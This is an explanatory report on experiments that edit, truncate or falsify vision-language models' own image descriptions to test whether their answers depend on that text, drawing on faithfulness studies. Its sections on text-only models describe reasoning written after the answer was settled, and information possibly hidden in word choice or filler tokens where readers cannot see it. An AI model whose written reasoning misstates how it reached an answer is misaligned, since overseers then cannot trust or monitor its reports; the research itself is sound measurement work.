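# Editing a model's own image descriptions to test whether its answers depend on them

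## Why edit what a model says it sees

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. When asked about a photograph or a chart, many VLMs describe what they see before they answer. The model can still use the image while answering, so the answer may depend on the description, the image, or both, even though readers would naturally take the description as its basis. To test this, researchers delete, shorten or replace the description, or keep it and change the image, and then check whether the answer changes.

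### From image to answer

A typical VLM has three parts, as in the open Alibaba models described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of numerical features. A small network, the merger, combines each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, a vector of the same width as those that represent pieces of words. A large language model then uses these tokens to produce the answer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the token counts for Google's Gemma 3. The encoder divides an 896×896-pixel image into patches of 14×14 pixels, which makes a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16×16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens per image.

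These vectors sit in the model's input next to the words of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then writes its reply one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before it computes the next. Attention lets each position in the sequence draw information from the positions before it. When the model picks its answer, those earlier positions include the image, the question and everything the model has written so far, and the architecture does not require the answer to depend on any one of them.

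In the describe-then-answer format, a model describes an image and then answers a question about it, with the image still in its context. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to always write a caption, then its reasoning, then its answer. In one of their examples, the model is given a picture of a table with eight p-values and asked how many are below 0.50. It lists all eight values in its caption, goes through them and counts four. It could have counted from its caption or from the picture.

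Other models don't write a separate caption. Their rationale, meaning all the text between the question and the answer, mixes inference with claims about what is in the image. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In a rationale for such a question, the claim about the image may be a single sentence saying that a hexagon is on top. The term "generated description" covers both a full caption and a single claim, as long as the model wrote it.

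### Two routes

The image can influence the answer in two ways:

- image → answer
- image → written description → answer

On the direct route, the model uses the image tokens when it answers. On the written route, the image shapes the description the model writes, and the model later uses that description to answer.

Suppose the image shows a red cup, and the model writes "The cup is red" and then answers "red". It could have taken the answer from its description or directly from the image. Matching errors don't show which, because one misperception can spoil the description and the answer separately. The order of writing doesn't show it either. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who developed several of these edits on text-only models, point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written before an answer doesn't necessarily cause it. If the model writes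 "blue" but answers "red", it clearly has not copied its description. But a researcher who waits for such cases may end up with an odd sample of questions.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, also distinguish a direct pathway from a "text-mediated" one, but their "text" is the model's internal states at the words of the question, before the model has written anything. They ran a model on two images with the same question and copied internal states from one run into the other. In Qwen3-VL-4B, copying the states at the question's words in every layer transferred the answer in 98% of cases when the question was about the relative position of two synthetic shapes, and in none when the task was to name a shape. So the states at the question's words may already contain some information from the image. Neither pathway goes through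 a written description, so both belong to what this report calls the direct route.

### Changing the text

With the image left in place, an experimenter can make several kinds of edit:

- Delete the description, or a single claim in it. If the answer survives, the model could manage without the text.
- Cut the text short and ask for the answer at that point. Repeating this after every sentence gives a record of when the answer settles.
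- Replace the text with filler, such as rows of dots or neutral prose of the same length. Filler separates the effect of the content from the effect of simply having more tokens before the answer.
- Change one claim, for example "red" to "blue", and keep the rest.
- Swap in a description of another image. It can be just as fluent as the original while being wrong about most of what is in front of the model.

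These edits differ in what they can establish. Deletion removes information without replacing it, so if the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the text, or it may have used it and turned to the image once the text was gone. Salazar and colleagues observed this kind of switching between models' internal pathways. When they disrupted the direct pathway, models rerouted through the other and kept up their performance. The researchers warn that an intervention can therefore reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. Changing a claim avoids part of the problem because the text then contradicts the image, and the answer cannot agree with both.

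Replacing the rationale with filler can also distort the results. When Zhang used neutral prose as filler, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points from the baseline, in which the model answers without writing anything visible first. The prose had changed which option letters the models preferred. Ending the model's turn before asking for the answer removed this effect and brought all eight models to within 2.3 points of the baseline. Without this second control, the drop could easily have been attributed to the length of the text.

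The apparent author of the description also matters. A caption that the experimenter writes in the prompt (a supplied caption) reaches the model as information from the user. The model might trust it more or less than its own words, so results on supplied captions may not carry over to generated descriptions.

### Changing the image

The complementary design keeps the text and changes the image. It works best with a twin image, a near-copy of the original with the correct answer reversed. Zhang made twins by swapping which of two shapes is in front, and by mirroring photographs for questions about left and right. The model then receives the twin with the text it wrote for the original. If it answers from the image, its answer should flip.

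This test is informative about how the image affects the answer because it holds the text fixed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead compares a model's answers and explanations for an original image and an edited one. After an edit removed a stroller from one photograph, Qwen3.5-9B's answer to "What is the woman pushing?" changed from "stroller" to "none". This is good evidence that the image matters. But when the model writes a new explanation for each image, the change may reach the answer either directly from the image or through the explanation. Keeping the old text rules out the second route.

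If the stored text ends with "so the answer is yes", the model can copy that answer without using the description or the image. Zhang therefore removed the concluding sentence before swapping the image.

### Prefilling, and when to read the answer

To present edited text as the model's own, experimenters use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply that the model must continue as if it had written it. This works because, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of open models, explains, chat models still only "continue a sequence of tokens", with special markers to show whose turn it is. The software leaves off the marker that normally ends a message, so the model continues from the last word. If a model keeps its reasoning in a separate field, a prefill in the ordinary reply ends the reasoning before generation starts, while a prefill in the reasoning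 field lets the model keep reasoning.

After editing the text, the experimenter can let the model continue writing or read its answer at once. For example, suppose a rationale's "The cup is red" has been changed to "The cup is blue". If the model continues, it might build on the blue cup or remark that the cup looks red after all, so the final answer reflects both the edit and everything the model wrote because of it. To read the answer at once, the experimenter adds a stub such as "Answer: (" and compares the probabilities of the option letters. This measures how strongly the text as it stands influences the answer, including any later sentence that still mentions a red cup.

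The two procedures can give very different results. Zhang replaced the first spatial claim in stored rationales with the true relation and left every later sentence unchanged. On questions that the models had answered correctly when asked directly but wrongly after reasoning, accuracy reached at most 16.5%. Zhang also let the models continue from the corrected claim, and across all questions with an identifiable claim, five of six models were then more accurate than when they answered directly. The correction worked mainly through the text that came after it. Researchers who read the answer immediately could easily miss such an effect, and if they let the model continue, they cannot attribute the whole effect to the edited sentence.

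These experiments are more limited on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that its Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefilled final message, although a developer may still insert model messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model's thinking is always on and that the interface omits its text by default. The interface also checks whether anything before a block of thinking has changed since the model produced it, and may reject the request if so. Zhang worked around such limits by giving closed models their stored visible reply as an earlier turn and asking for the option letter in a new one. This is a looser test than a prefill, because the reply is already a finished statement and the model may reason out of sight before it gives the letter.

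### Text effect and image effect

Two subtractions quantify these effects. Let v be the image, d the description and y the model's original answer. A prime marks a changed version, and the question stays the same.

Text effect = P(y | v, d) − P(y | v, d′)

Image effect = P(y | v, d) − P(y | v′, d)

P(y | v, d) is the probability that the model gives its original answer y, whether or not y is correct, when it has image v and description d. The text effect is the drop in that probability when only the description changes, and the image effect is the drop when only the image changes.

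In an invented example, an experimenter shows a model an image of a cup and records how often it answers "red" under each combination of image and text.

| | Text: "The cup is red" | Text: "The cup is blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cup | 95% | 20% |
| Image of a blue cup | 88% | 4% |

When the cup is red and the text describes it as red, this imaginary model answers "red" 95% of the time. Changing only the text lowers that share to 20%, a text effect of 75 points. Changing only the image lowers it to 88%, an image effect of 7 points. When the text and image conflict, the model's answers mostly match the text.

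The other cells show that the size of an effect depends on the starting point, which is a reason not to treat these figures as fixed properties of the model. With the blue text in place, changing the image from red to blue moves the share from 20% to 4%, or 16 points instead of 7. Changing image and text together moves it by 91 points, more than the 82-point sum of the two separate effects. We also can't tell from the 20% what the model answered in the remaining cases, where it might have said "blue" or refused to choose.

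A small image effect is also hard to interpret without the direct answer as a baseline, because the model may be unable to see the relevant feature. In Zhang's tests on overlapping shapes, swapping in the twin moved the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 2.0 points when its own text stayed fixed. The swap moved its direct answers by only 3.0 points, so the 2.0-point effect alone doesn't show that the model relied strongly on its text.

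A large text effect is not in itself a fault. A coherent reasoner should follow its own text, as Zhang remarks, and this does no harm if the description is accurate. Both effects are also hard to interpret because they come from a staged conflict between the text and the image. A model that sees colours well would seldom write "blue" when shown a red cup, so the 75 points measure which source the model follows when the two disagree. In an ordinary run they agree, and either one might have been enough to produce the answer.

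In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) use two closely related measures, called Textual Effect and Visual Effect. Their models zoom in on parts of the image while reasoning. They measure Visual Effect by replacing those zoomed-in crops while keeping the original image in context, so it is narrower than the image effect defined above. They also score changes in accuracy, so a switch from one wrong answer to another is not counted. They present the measures as a diagnostic probe and say they do not strictly identify causal effects. That caution is sensible for any figure obtained by putting text and image in conflict.

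### Truth, agreement and dependence

Three questions about a model's image description are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the model's answer agrees with it, and whether the answer depends on it. A person can check truth by looking at the image and agreement by reading the text, but testing dependence requires changing something and running the model again. A model that correctly writes "The cup is red" and then answers "red" passes the first two checks, even if it would have given the same answer with the sentence deleted. If a model instead writes "blue" about a red cup and answers "blue" because of it, the description is false, but the answer agrees with it and depends on it completely.

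*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether an image supports a message persuasively. It measured whether the image supported a model's rationale, whether the decision was consistent with that rationale, and whether the decision depended on the visual evidence cited. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine, though human raters had found the image unpersuasive. The machine may well be there, and the verdict fits the stated reason, but neither fact shows that the verdict depended on the machine. To test for dependence, the researchers changed the visual evidence that the rationale cited and measured how far the decision shifted. They were therefore testing the effect of the evidence in the picture, not the wording of the rationale.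 Training on rationales from larger models made the written claims better supported by the images and the decisions more consistent with the text, but involved a trade-off in how sensitive the decisions were to the cited evidence.

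## Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning text

Researchers first tried most of these edits on text-only models. Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra. For each question they sampled 100 rationales, which averaged four sentences, then asked for the most likely answer and recorded the probabilities of the option letters.

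They wanted to rule out three ways in which a rationale could mislead its reader. The model might settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards, which they call post-hoc reasoning. It might use the extra tokens for computation that the words don't show. Or it might encode information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss.

### Four edits

The early answering test checks for post-hoc reasoning. The experimenter asks the model for its answer with no rationale, then again after each sentence of the rationale. If an answer matches the one given after the full rationale, the missing sentences didn't change it. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the rationale kept, and measured the area above that curve. The area is zero if cutting never changes the answer, and it grows as the answer depends more on later sentences.

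Adding mistakes tests the same thing, but changes text instead of removing it. A second model rewrites one sentence to include an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

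| Question set | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
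| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Writing a rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Sensitivity to the text was a poor guide to how much the text improved accuracy. LogiQA answers were the second most sensitive to cuts, yet reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point.

Post-hoc text can still be accurate. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* compared explanations written before and after the answer in eight VLMs. Explanations written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but they were more likely to mention an object when removing it from the image had shifted the model's answer probabilities a lot.

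Early answering remains in use on newer text-only models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after each step by inserting the marker that ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening words of an answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cuts where the model was least certain of its next token. Its most aggressive cut removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by only 8.6%.

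Replacing the rationale with filler tests whether extra tokens help regardless of what they contain. Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots, up to the length of the longest rationale sampled for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight question sets, and it dropped slightly on some.

That result no longer holds for every model. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. When they copied the internal states at the dots from one problem into another, the first problem's answer became much more likely, so the model had stored results at the dots. The gain depends heavily on the task and the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every filler helped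 Qwen3-235B count variables but none helped it with arithmetic. In multiplication, lists of animals or fruits cut its accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero. *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect in frontier models on average across benchmarks. Anyone who replaces an image description with filler therefore needs to check how that filler affects accuracy on that task, as Zhang did for spatial questions.

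Paraphrasing tests for information hidden in the wording. A model that hasn't seen the question rewords the beginning of the rationale, and the original model continues from the reworded text. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, which would survive any rewording. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all the sets, so the wording seems to have contributed little.

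They also compared models of different sizes, testing each only with the full rationale and with none. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. A model that can already do the task depends less on its text. The same presumably applies to images. Asked the colour of a single cup, a model may give the same answer however much of its text is cut, because it can get the colour from the image.

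In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) turned this into an objection to the tests. When a rationale hardly improves accuracy, an answer that stays the same after an edit may come from the question alone. They ran these tests and several others on 11 text-only models. The share of examples that LLaMA 2-7B passed on one dataset ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On the same dataset, GPT-2's answers hardly changed after any edit, so it scored 0% on the three tests that count a changed answer as faithful and 100% on the paraphrasing test, which counts an unchanged answer as faithful. They concluded that such tests measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other rather than whether its text reflects its internal process.

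### The same edits with an image in view

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) then extended the tests to VLMs. They applied all four edits to BakLLaVA and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Mistral and the other on Vicuna. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, and the image stayed in the prompt throughout. On the VQA and GQA datasets, the models answered questions in their own words. On MSCOCO, FoilIt and VALSE, they chose between a correct caption and a near-copy with one phrase changed so that it no longer fit the image. The edit tests used 100 examples from each dataset or VALSE category.

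Early answering here means cutting the text once, not after every sentence. In the two cut rationales that Parcalabescu and Frank print, a little over a third of the text remains. They use dots as filler, and in their text-only work a helper model wrote the paraphrases. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), which takes its settings from that text-only work, describes truncating one-third of the explanation and replacing each character with an ellipsis. Scores from papers that remove different amounts of text can't be compared directly.

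On the free-form tasks, the edits changed 99% to 100% of answers in every model, but this count treats any difference in wording as a change. In one example, the image shows a man riding a horse in a city street, and the question is where the horse is. After its full rationale, BakLLaVA answered "5. There is a horse", continuing its own numbered list. After the rationale was cut short, it answered that the horse was standing on the side. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's answer changed from an unusable phrase about pedestrians to "0.285". The test counts both models as faithful here, although the answers were often not sensible even before the edit. Reasoning also made these models less accurate. BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA was 72% when it answered directly and 31% when it answered after a rationale.

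Parcalabescu and Frank consider the multiple-choice results meaningful because a program can compare letters reliably. They report the percentage of examples that pass each test, and an example passes the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same. The table below shows the percentage of changed answers for every test, so its paraphrasing figures are 100 minus the reported ones.

| Model and task | Cut short | Filler | Mistake added | Paraphrased |
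|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA, VALSE and FoilIt | 36% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, VALSE and FoilIt | 45% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, VALSE and FoilIt | 51% | 52% | 57% | 52% |
| BakLLaVA, MSCOCO | 22% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, MSCOCO | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, MSCOCO | 40% | 35% | 38% | 37% |

These figures are weak evidence that the answers depend on what the text says. In each model, paraphrasing the text changed the answer about as often as replacing it with a row of dots, even though the paraphrase keeps the meaning. On MSCOCO, all three models were at least 98% accurate with or without a rationale. Since there are only two options, a changed answer there is almost always wrong or unusable, and the models would have done better with no text. The most likely explanation is that any change to the prompt altered a fairly constant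 share of answers. This is visible only with the paraphrase column, so measuring the text's effect from the truncated run alone would miss it.

Parcalabescu and Frank prefer a measure that needs no edits to the rationale. It is based on Shapley values, which estimate how much each word or image patch in the input contributes to an output. The method hides many subsets of the words and patches, and records how the probability of the output changes when a given word or patch is restored. The average change is the contribution of that word or patch, and it can be negative.

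Text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

CC-SHAP = cosine similarity of C(answer) and C(explanation)

Φ_T is the sum of the absolute contributions of all text tokens, and Φ_I is the same sum for the image patches. C(answer) lists how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer, and C(explanation) lists how much each piece contributed to the explanation. CC-SHAP is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

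For these measures they added a newer model, mPLUG-Owl3. On VQA, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the contributions to the answer in the four models, but only 61% to 83% of the contributions to a rationale. The image therefore mattered more when the models were explaining than when they were answering. The answer in this comparison comes before any explanation, so "text" means the question and the instructions around it. The percentages don't measure how much an answer depends on a generated description that is already in the context.

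CC-SHAP and the edit tests don't agree well. The three models that scored 100% for early answering on VQA had CC-SHAP values for their rationales of 0.11, −0.09 and 0.13. On VALSE and FoilIt, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's answers changed most often, but its average CC-SHAP was −0.03, almost the same as BakLLaVA's −0.02. The highest value, 0.34 on VQA, was for mPLUG-Owl3, which was not included in the edit tests.

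### Watching the answer form

Cutting the reasoning once shows the answer at only two points. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answer through the whole rationale in 18 open VLMs from the Qwen and InternVL families. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests in general. The other six had extra training, or a special mode, for reasoning at length. The questions came from MathVerse (geometry and other mathematics with diagrams), PhyX (physics) and ScienceQA (school science).

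In the main experiments, each model wrote at most five reasoning steps of one or two sentences each. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, added "Answer:" and read the model's probability for each option letter, with the image still in the input. They call the probability of the correct letter the model's confidence. They plot this confidence from the direct answer to the last step to get a trajectory for each question.

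When the final answer was right, the model's confidence in it rose over the course of the rationale. When the final answer was wrong, the probability of the correct option fell while that of the wrong choice stayed high or rose. The curves for the two groups separated within the first steps. Sorting the questions by final answer guarantees a separation by the end, but not one this early. The researchers call this pattern answer inertia, meaning that the model commits to an answer early and later steps reinforce it more often than they revise it.

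They located the commitment at the earliest step after which the preferred answer never changed. In a check without the five-step limit, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reached this point after 1.3 steps on average when it was right. The median was zero, so in at least half of those cases the direct answer was already the final one. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking took 4.8 steps on average when it was right and 2.9 when it was wrong. The gap between modes was smaller for InternVL3.5-8B, which took 0.9 steps without its reasoning mode and 2.0 with it when it was right.

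Measuring accuracy at each cut shows how much the reasoning steps add to it. On MathVerse, the reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate with more of the rationale, while the instruction-tuned models' accuracy changed much less. On ScienceQA, most models were already accurate with little or no reasoning text, and hardly improved with more.

The counts for two Qwen models on MathVerse questions with full text help to explain this contrast.

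| | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right directly and after reasoning | 242 | 122 |
| Right directly, wrong after reasoning | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong directly, right after reasoning | 96 | 185 |
| Wrong directly and after reasoning | 68 | 124 |

The instruction-tuned model answered 62% of the 436 questions correctly without a rationale and 78% with one. The reasoning-trained model went from 29% to 70%, so it depended much more on its text. But its score without a rationale was unusually low, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That may be due more to forcing the model to skip the reasoning it was trained to do than to what it could see in the diagram.

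Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also calculate a net gain, which is the share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrects minus the share of initially right answers that it overturns. For the questions in the table, the net gain is 48 points for the instruction-tuned model and 56 for the reasoning-trained one. Both models corrected just under 60% of their initial errors, but the instruction-tuned model overturned 11% of its right answers and the reasoning-trained model only 4%. Inertia is a matter of degree, since 126 of the instruction-tuned model's 436 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

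When the whole problem, including its wording, was inside the image, the net gain fell to 21 points for the instruction-tuned model and 35 for the reasoning-trained one. The paper states that instruction-tuned models improve most in this vision-only setting, but these counts show the opposite, so that general claim needs some caution.

A reasoning step with little content may be enough to change a model's answer. In one geometry question, two lines cross, angle 1 is 50° and the model must find angle 2. The diagram places the angles opposite each other, so they are equal. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose 50° when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it already preferred 130° after a first step that contained only the remark that the problem was about two intersecting lines. The false claim that the angles are adjacent came later and supported an answer the model had already switched to. Correcting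 only that claim would have left the source of the switch in the context.

### Why an answer can survive a cut

In a text-only model, an unchanged answer after truncation is usually taken as a sign that the missing text was unnecessary. An image adds another place for the answer to come from. Suppose a photograph shows some cyclists, and the question is how many wear helmets. A model writes: "There are five cyclists. Two of them are bareheaded. That leaves three with helmets." The experimenter deletes the last sentence, and the model still answers "three". At least three explanations fit:

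- The answer was already settled before the model wrote anything.
- The remaining text is enough, because five minus two is three.
- The model read the image again when asked, and counted the helmets.

Deleting the end of a rationale rules out none of these explanations. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so the cut doesn't change the internal states at the image, the question or the remaining sentences. If the model had already worked out the answer at those positions, the answer is still available. The two numbers in the text and the helmets in the picture are also still available. With only two options, the answer may also stay the same by luck.

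Removing the whole rationale helps test the first explanation, that the answer was settled in advance. If the model answers "four" without a rationale, then "three" was not settled in advance, and something about the written text made a difference. If it still answers "three", it may nevertheless have used the text in the original run, as with any deletion. Getting a direct answer from a reasoning-trained model may require an empty thinking block to suppress its usual reasoning.

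Cutting the text after each sentence can also show where the answer changes. If the answer moves from "four" to "three" once the second sentence is present, that sentence affected it. But truncation can't show whether the sentence supplied a number for the subtraction or changed how the model used the image, for instance by making the bareheaded cyclists more prominent in a new count. For the same reason, answer inertia shows only that the output stopped changing across the later steps. The model may still have been drawing on the text, the image or both at every cut.

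After cutting the rationale short, an experimenter has to change what the model can see to separate the text's effect on the answer from the image's. If the model still reaches the same answer from the shortened rationale without the image, the remaining text was enough. Replacing the image with a twin image tests whether the answer still depends on what the image shows.

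## Planting a false description

Unlike a rationale that has been cut short, a false description contradicts the image, so the answer can't agree with both. Researchers have planted false descriptions in an earlier reply attributed to the model, in the user's message, and at the start of the reply the model is about to write.

### Hallucination snowballing

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. A hallucination here is a claim that doesn't match the image, and "snowballing" means that one such claim leads a model to make others it otherwise wouldn't have made.

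In a pilot, researchers asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images in detail and looked for false claims in the descriptions. They then asked each model about what it had got wrong, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one. When a model answered correctly in the fresh conversation, its answer in the original conversation repeated the false claim more than 59% of the time.

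Mistakes like these are slow to collect, and each model makes different ones, so Zhong and colleagues made their own for the main test, working backwards from the answer. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a boy's trousers, which are blue.

1. ChatGPT writes a false answer, for example "red".
2. The researchers' program alters a sentence stating the relevant fact, along with existing notes on parts of the image, to fit the false answer.
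3. ChatGPT turns the altered notes into a detailed description of the whole scene, which has to imply that the trousers are red.
4. ChatGPT checks that the description contradicts the true answer and that a reader could deduce the false one from it. Descriptions that fail are thrown out.
5. The description goes into the conversation as the model's own reply to an earlier request to describe the image. The user then asks about the trousers, with the image still in context.

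Starting from the answer ensures that the false description supports a different one. A description that invented a blue bicycle would also be false, but "blue" would still be the right answer about the trousers.

This produced 4,973 conversations. The questions came from GQA, a dataset of questions about objects and their properties in photographs. Each model also answered the same questions with no earlier conversation. Zhong and colleagues ran two further controls on the open models only, replacing the false description with either a true one or an exchange unrelated to the image.

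| Model | Question alone | After irrelevant exchange | After true description | After false description | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71% | 65% | 89% | 15% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 75% | 75% | 93% | 3% | 97% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 60% | 55% | 86% | 5% | 94% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62% | 56% | 75% | 21% | 72% |
| GPT-4V | 60% | not tested | not tested | 52% | 28% |

The last column covers only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked alone, and gives the share it no longer answered correctly after the false description. This share ranged from 72% to 97% across the 15 open models. In most of these cases, the model switched to the planted answer.

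Conversation length is unlikely to explain the result, because a true description in the same position raised accuracy well above the level for the question alone. On the same images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 74 points higher with the true description than with the false one. This difference is similar to the text effect defined earlier, but it is based on the number of correct answers rather than the probability of the original answer.

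GPT-4V was much less affected by the planted description and sometimes corrected it. Its score on the questions alone is probably too low, since it refused to answer about 12% of them. All these models are now several generations old, and the open ones had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no training, called residual visual decoding. When choosing each token of the answer, the model computes its scores twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the image and the current question. The method then mixes them:

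Final score = α × score(image, question) + (1 − α) × score(image, history, question)

α = min(β × D, 1)

D measures how much the image changes the model's prediction when the history is absent. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. β is a constant, set to 2 in the main tests. If the image changes the prediction a lot, the question is probably about the image, and α rises to give the history less weight. If the image changes it little, the question may be about something said earlier, so the history keeps its influence.

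This method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 15% to 33%, and ShareGPT4V's from 16% to 38%. To check that the models could still use the conversation, the researchers hid a six-digit number in the earlier reply and asked for it. LLaVA-1.5 found it 92% of the time, compared with 93% without the method. Telling the models to answer from the image didn't help.

So the models could have got many of these answers from the image, but used the text instead. The remedy partly hides the text rather than making a model better at weighing it against the image. Even with the remedy, LLaVA-1.5 stayed far below the 71% it reached without the text.

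### Stopping the reasoning or starting it wrongly

The models in that study mostly answered in a word or phrase. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested five open models, developed by other groups, that reason in writing before answering. All five started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

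Their training differs in other ways. SpaceR learned to map where objects are, and Video-R1 learned from videos as well as images. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker first imitated written reasoning produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model. ViGoRL-Spatial learned to tie its reasoning steps to coordinates in the image.

The main questions come from 3DSRBench, CV-Bench, WhatsUp and two parts of Spatial-MM. They are about simple visual facts, such as how many chairs there are or which object is closer to the camera. Three broader benchmarks, MMBench, MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*-Bench, serve as a further check.

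Suppose the question is whether a lamp is above a table, and it is. The three conditions work like this:

- **Stop-Think** fills the model's reasoning with "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." and closes it, so the model has to answer without reasoning.
- **Wrong-Think** starts the reasoning with a restatement of the question and the claim that the image shows the lamp is not above the table. The model continues from there.
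- **Wrong-Caption** puts the claim in the user's message, before the question: "This is an image where the lamp is not above the table."

For most questions, a program picks a wrong option at random and fits it into a template.

Stop-Think made little difference. In 25 comparisons, covering five models on five main benchmarks, accuracy fell in 12, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was 2.3 points. The largest gains were on about 310 multi-step questions from Spatial-MM, where SpaceR rose from 54.4% to 60.5% and ViGoRL-Spatial from 56.0% to 61.2%. The table in Zhao and colleagues' paper doesn't support their claim that Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed the most. Losses were larger on the broader benchmarks, reaching 6.4 points for VLAA-Thinker on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

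The false text reduced accuracy much more, with substantial drops under both Wrong-Think and Wrong-Caption. The models differed most under Wrong-Think. For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, a false start drove the probability of the correct option letter close to zero. On MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*-Bench, several models' accuracy nearly collapsed. The same pattern appeared in InternVL3-8B and in a spatial-reasoning model built on it, so it isn't limited to the Qwen family.

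These results support the earlier warning about deletion tests. The models did about as well without any reasoning as before, but they often followed a false claim when the reasoning contained one.

Some models recovered from a false description. Vision-R1's reasoning, for example, began with the false claim that a boat was far from some potted plants. The model then wrote "Wait, no, wait", described the plants as next to the boat, and answered correctly. Other recoveries relied on general knowledge. A model might reject the claim that a kite was lower than a volleyball because kites usually fly high, which it could do without looking at the image. A correct answer after a false description therefore does not prove that the model went back to the image.

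### Doubtful text, true text and permission to abstain

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the false text by adding "but I think" to the end of the false start and a remark such as "But I could be wrong" after the false caption. Both additions restored much of the lost accuracy on the main benchmarks. The probability of the correct letter often came close to its normal level, so the model could still get information from the image despite the false text. On the three broader benchmarks, the recovery was only partial.

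The recovery after a false start may be less impressive than it looks. "The lamp is not above the table, but I think" has few natural continuations other than that the lamp is above the table, so on a yes-or-no question, the words "but I think" nearly determine the answer. The disclaimer after a caption doesn't have this problem, because it expresses doubt without steering the next sentence.

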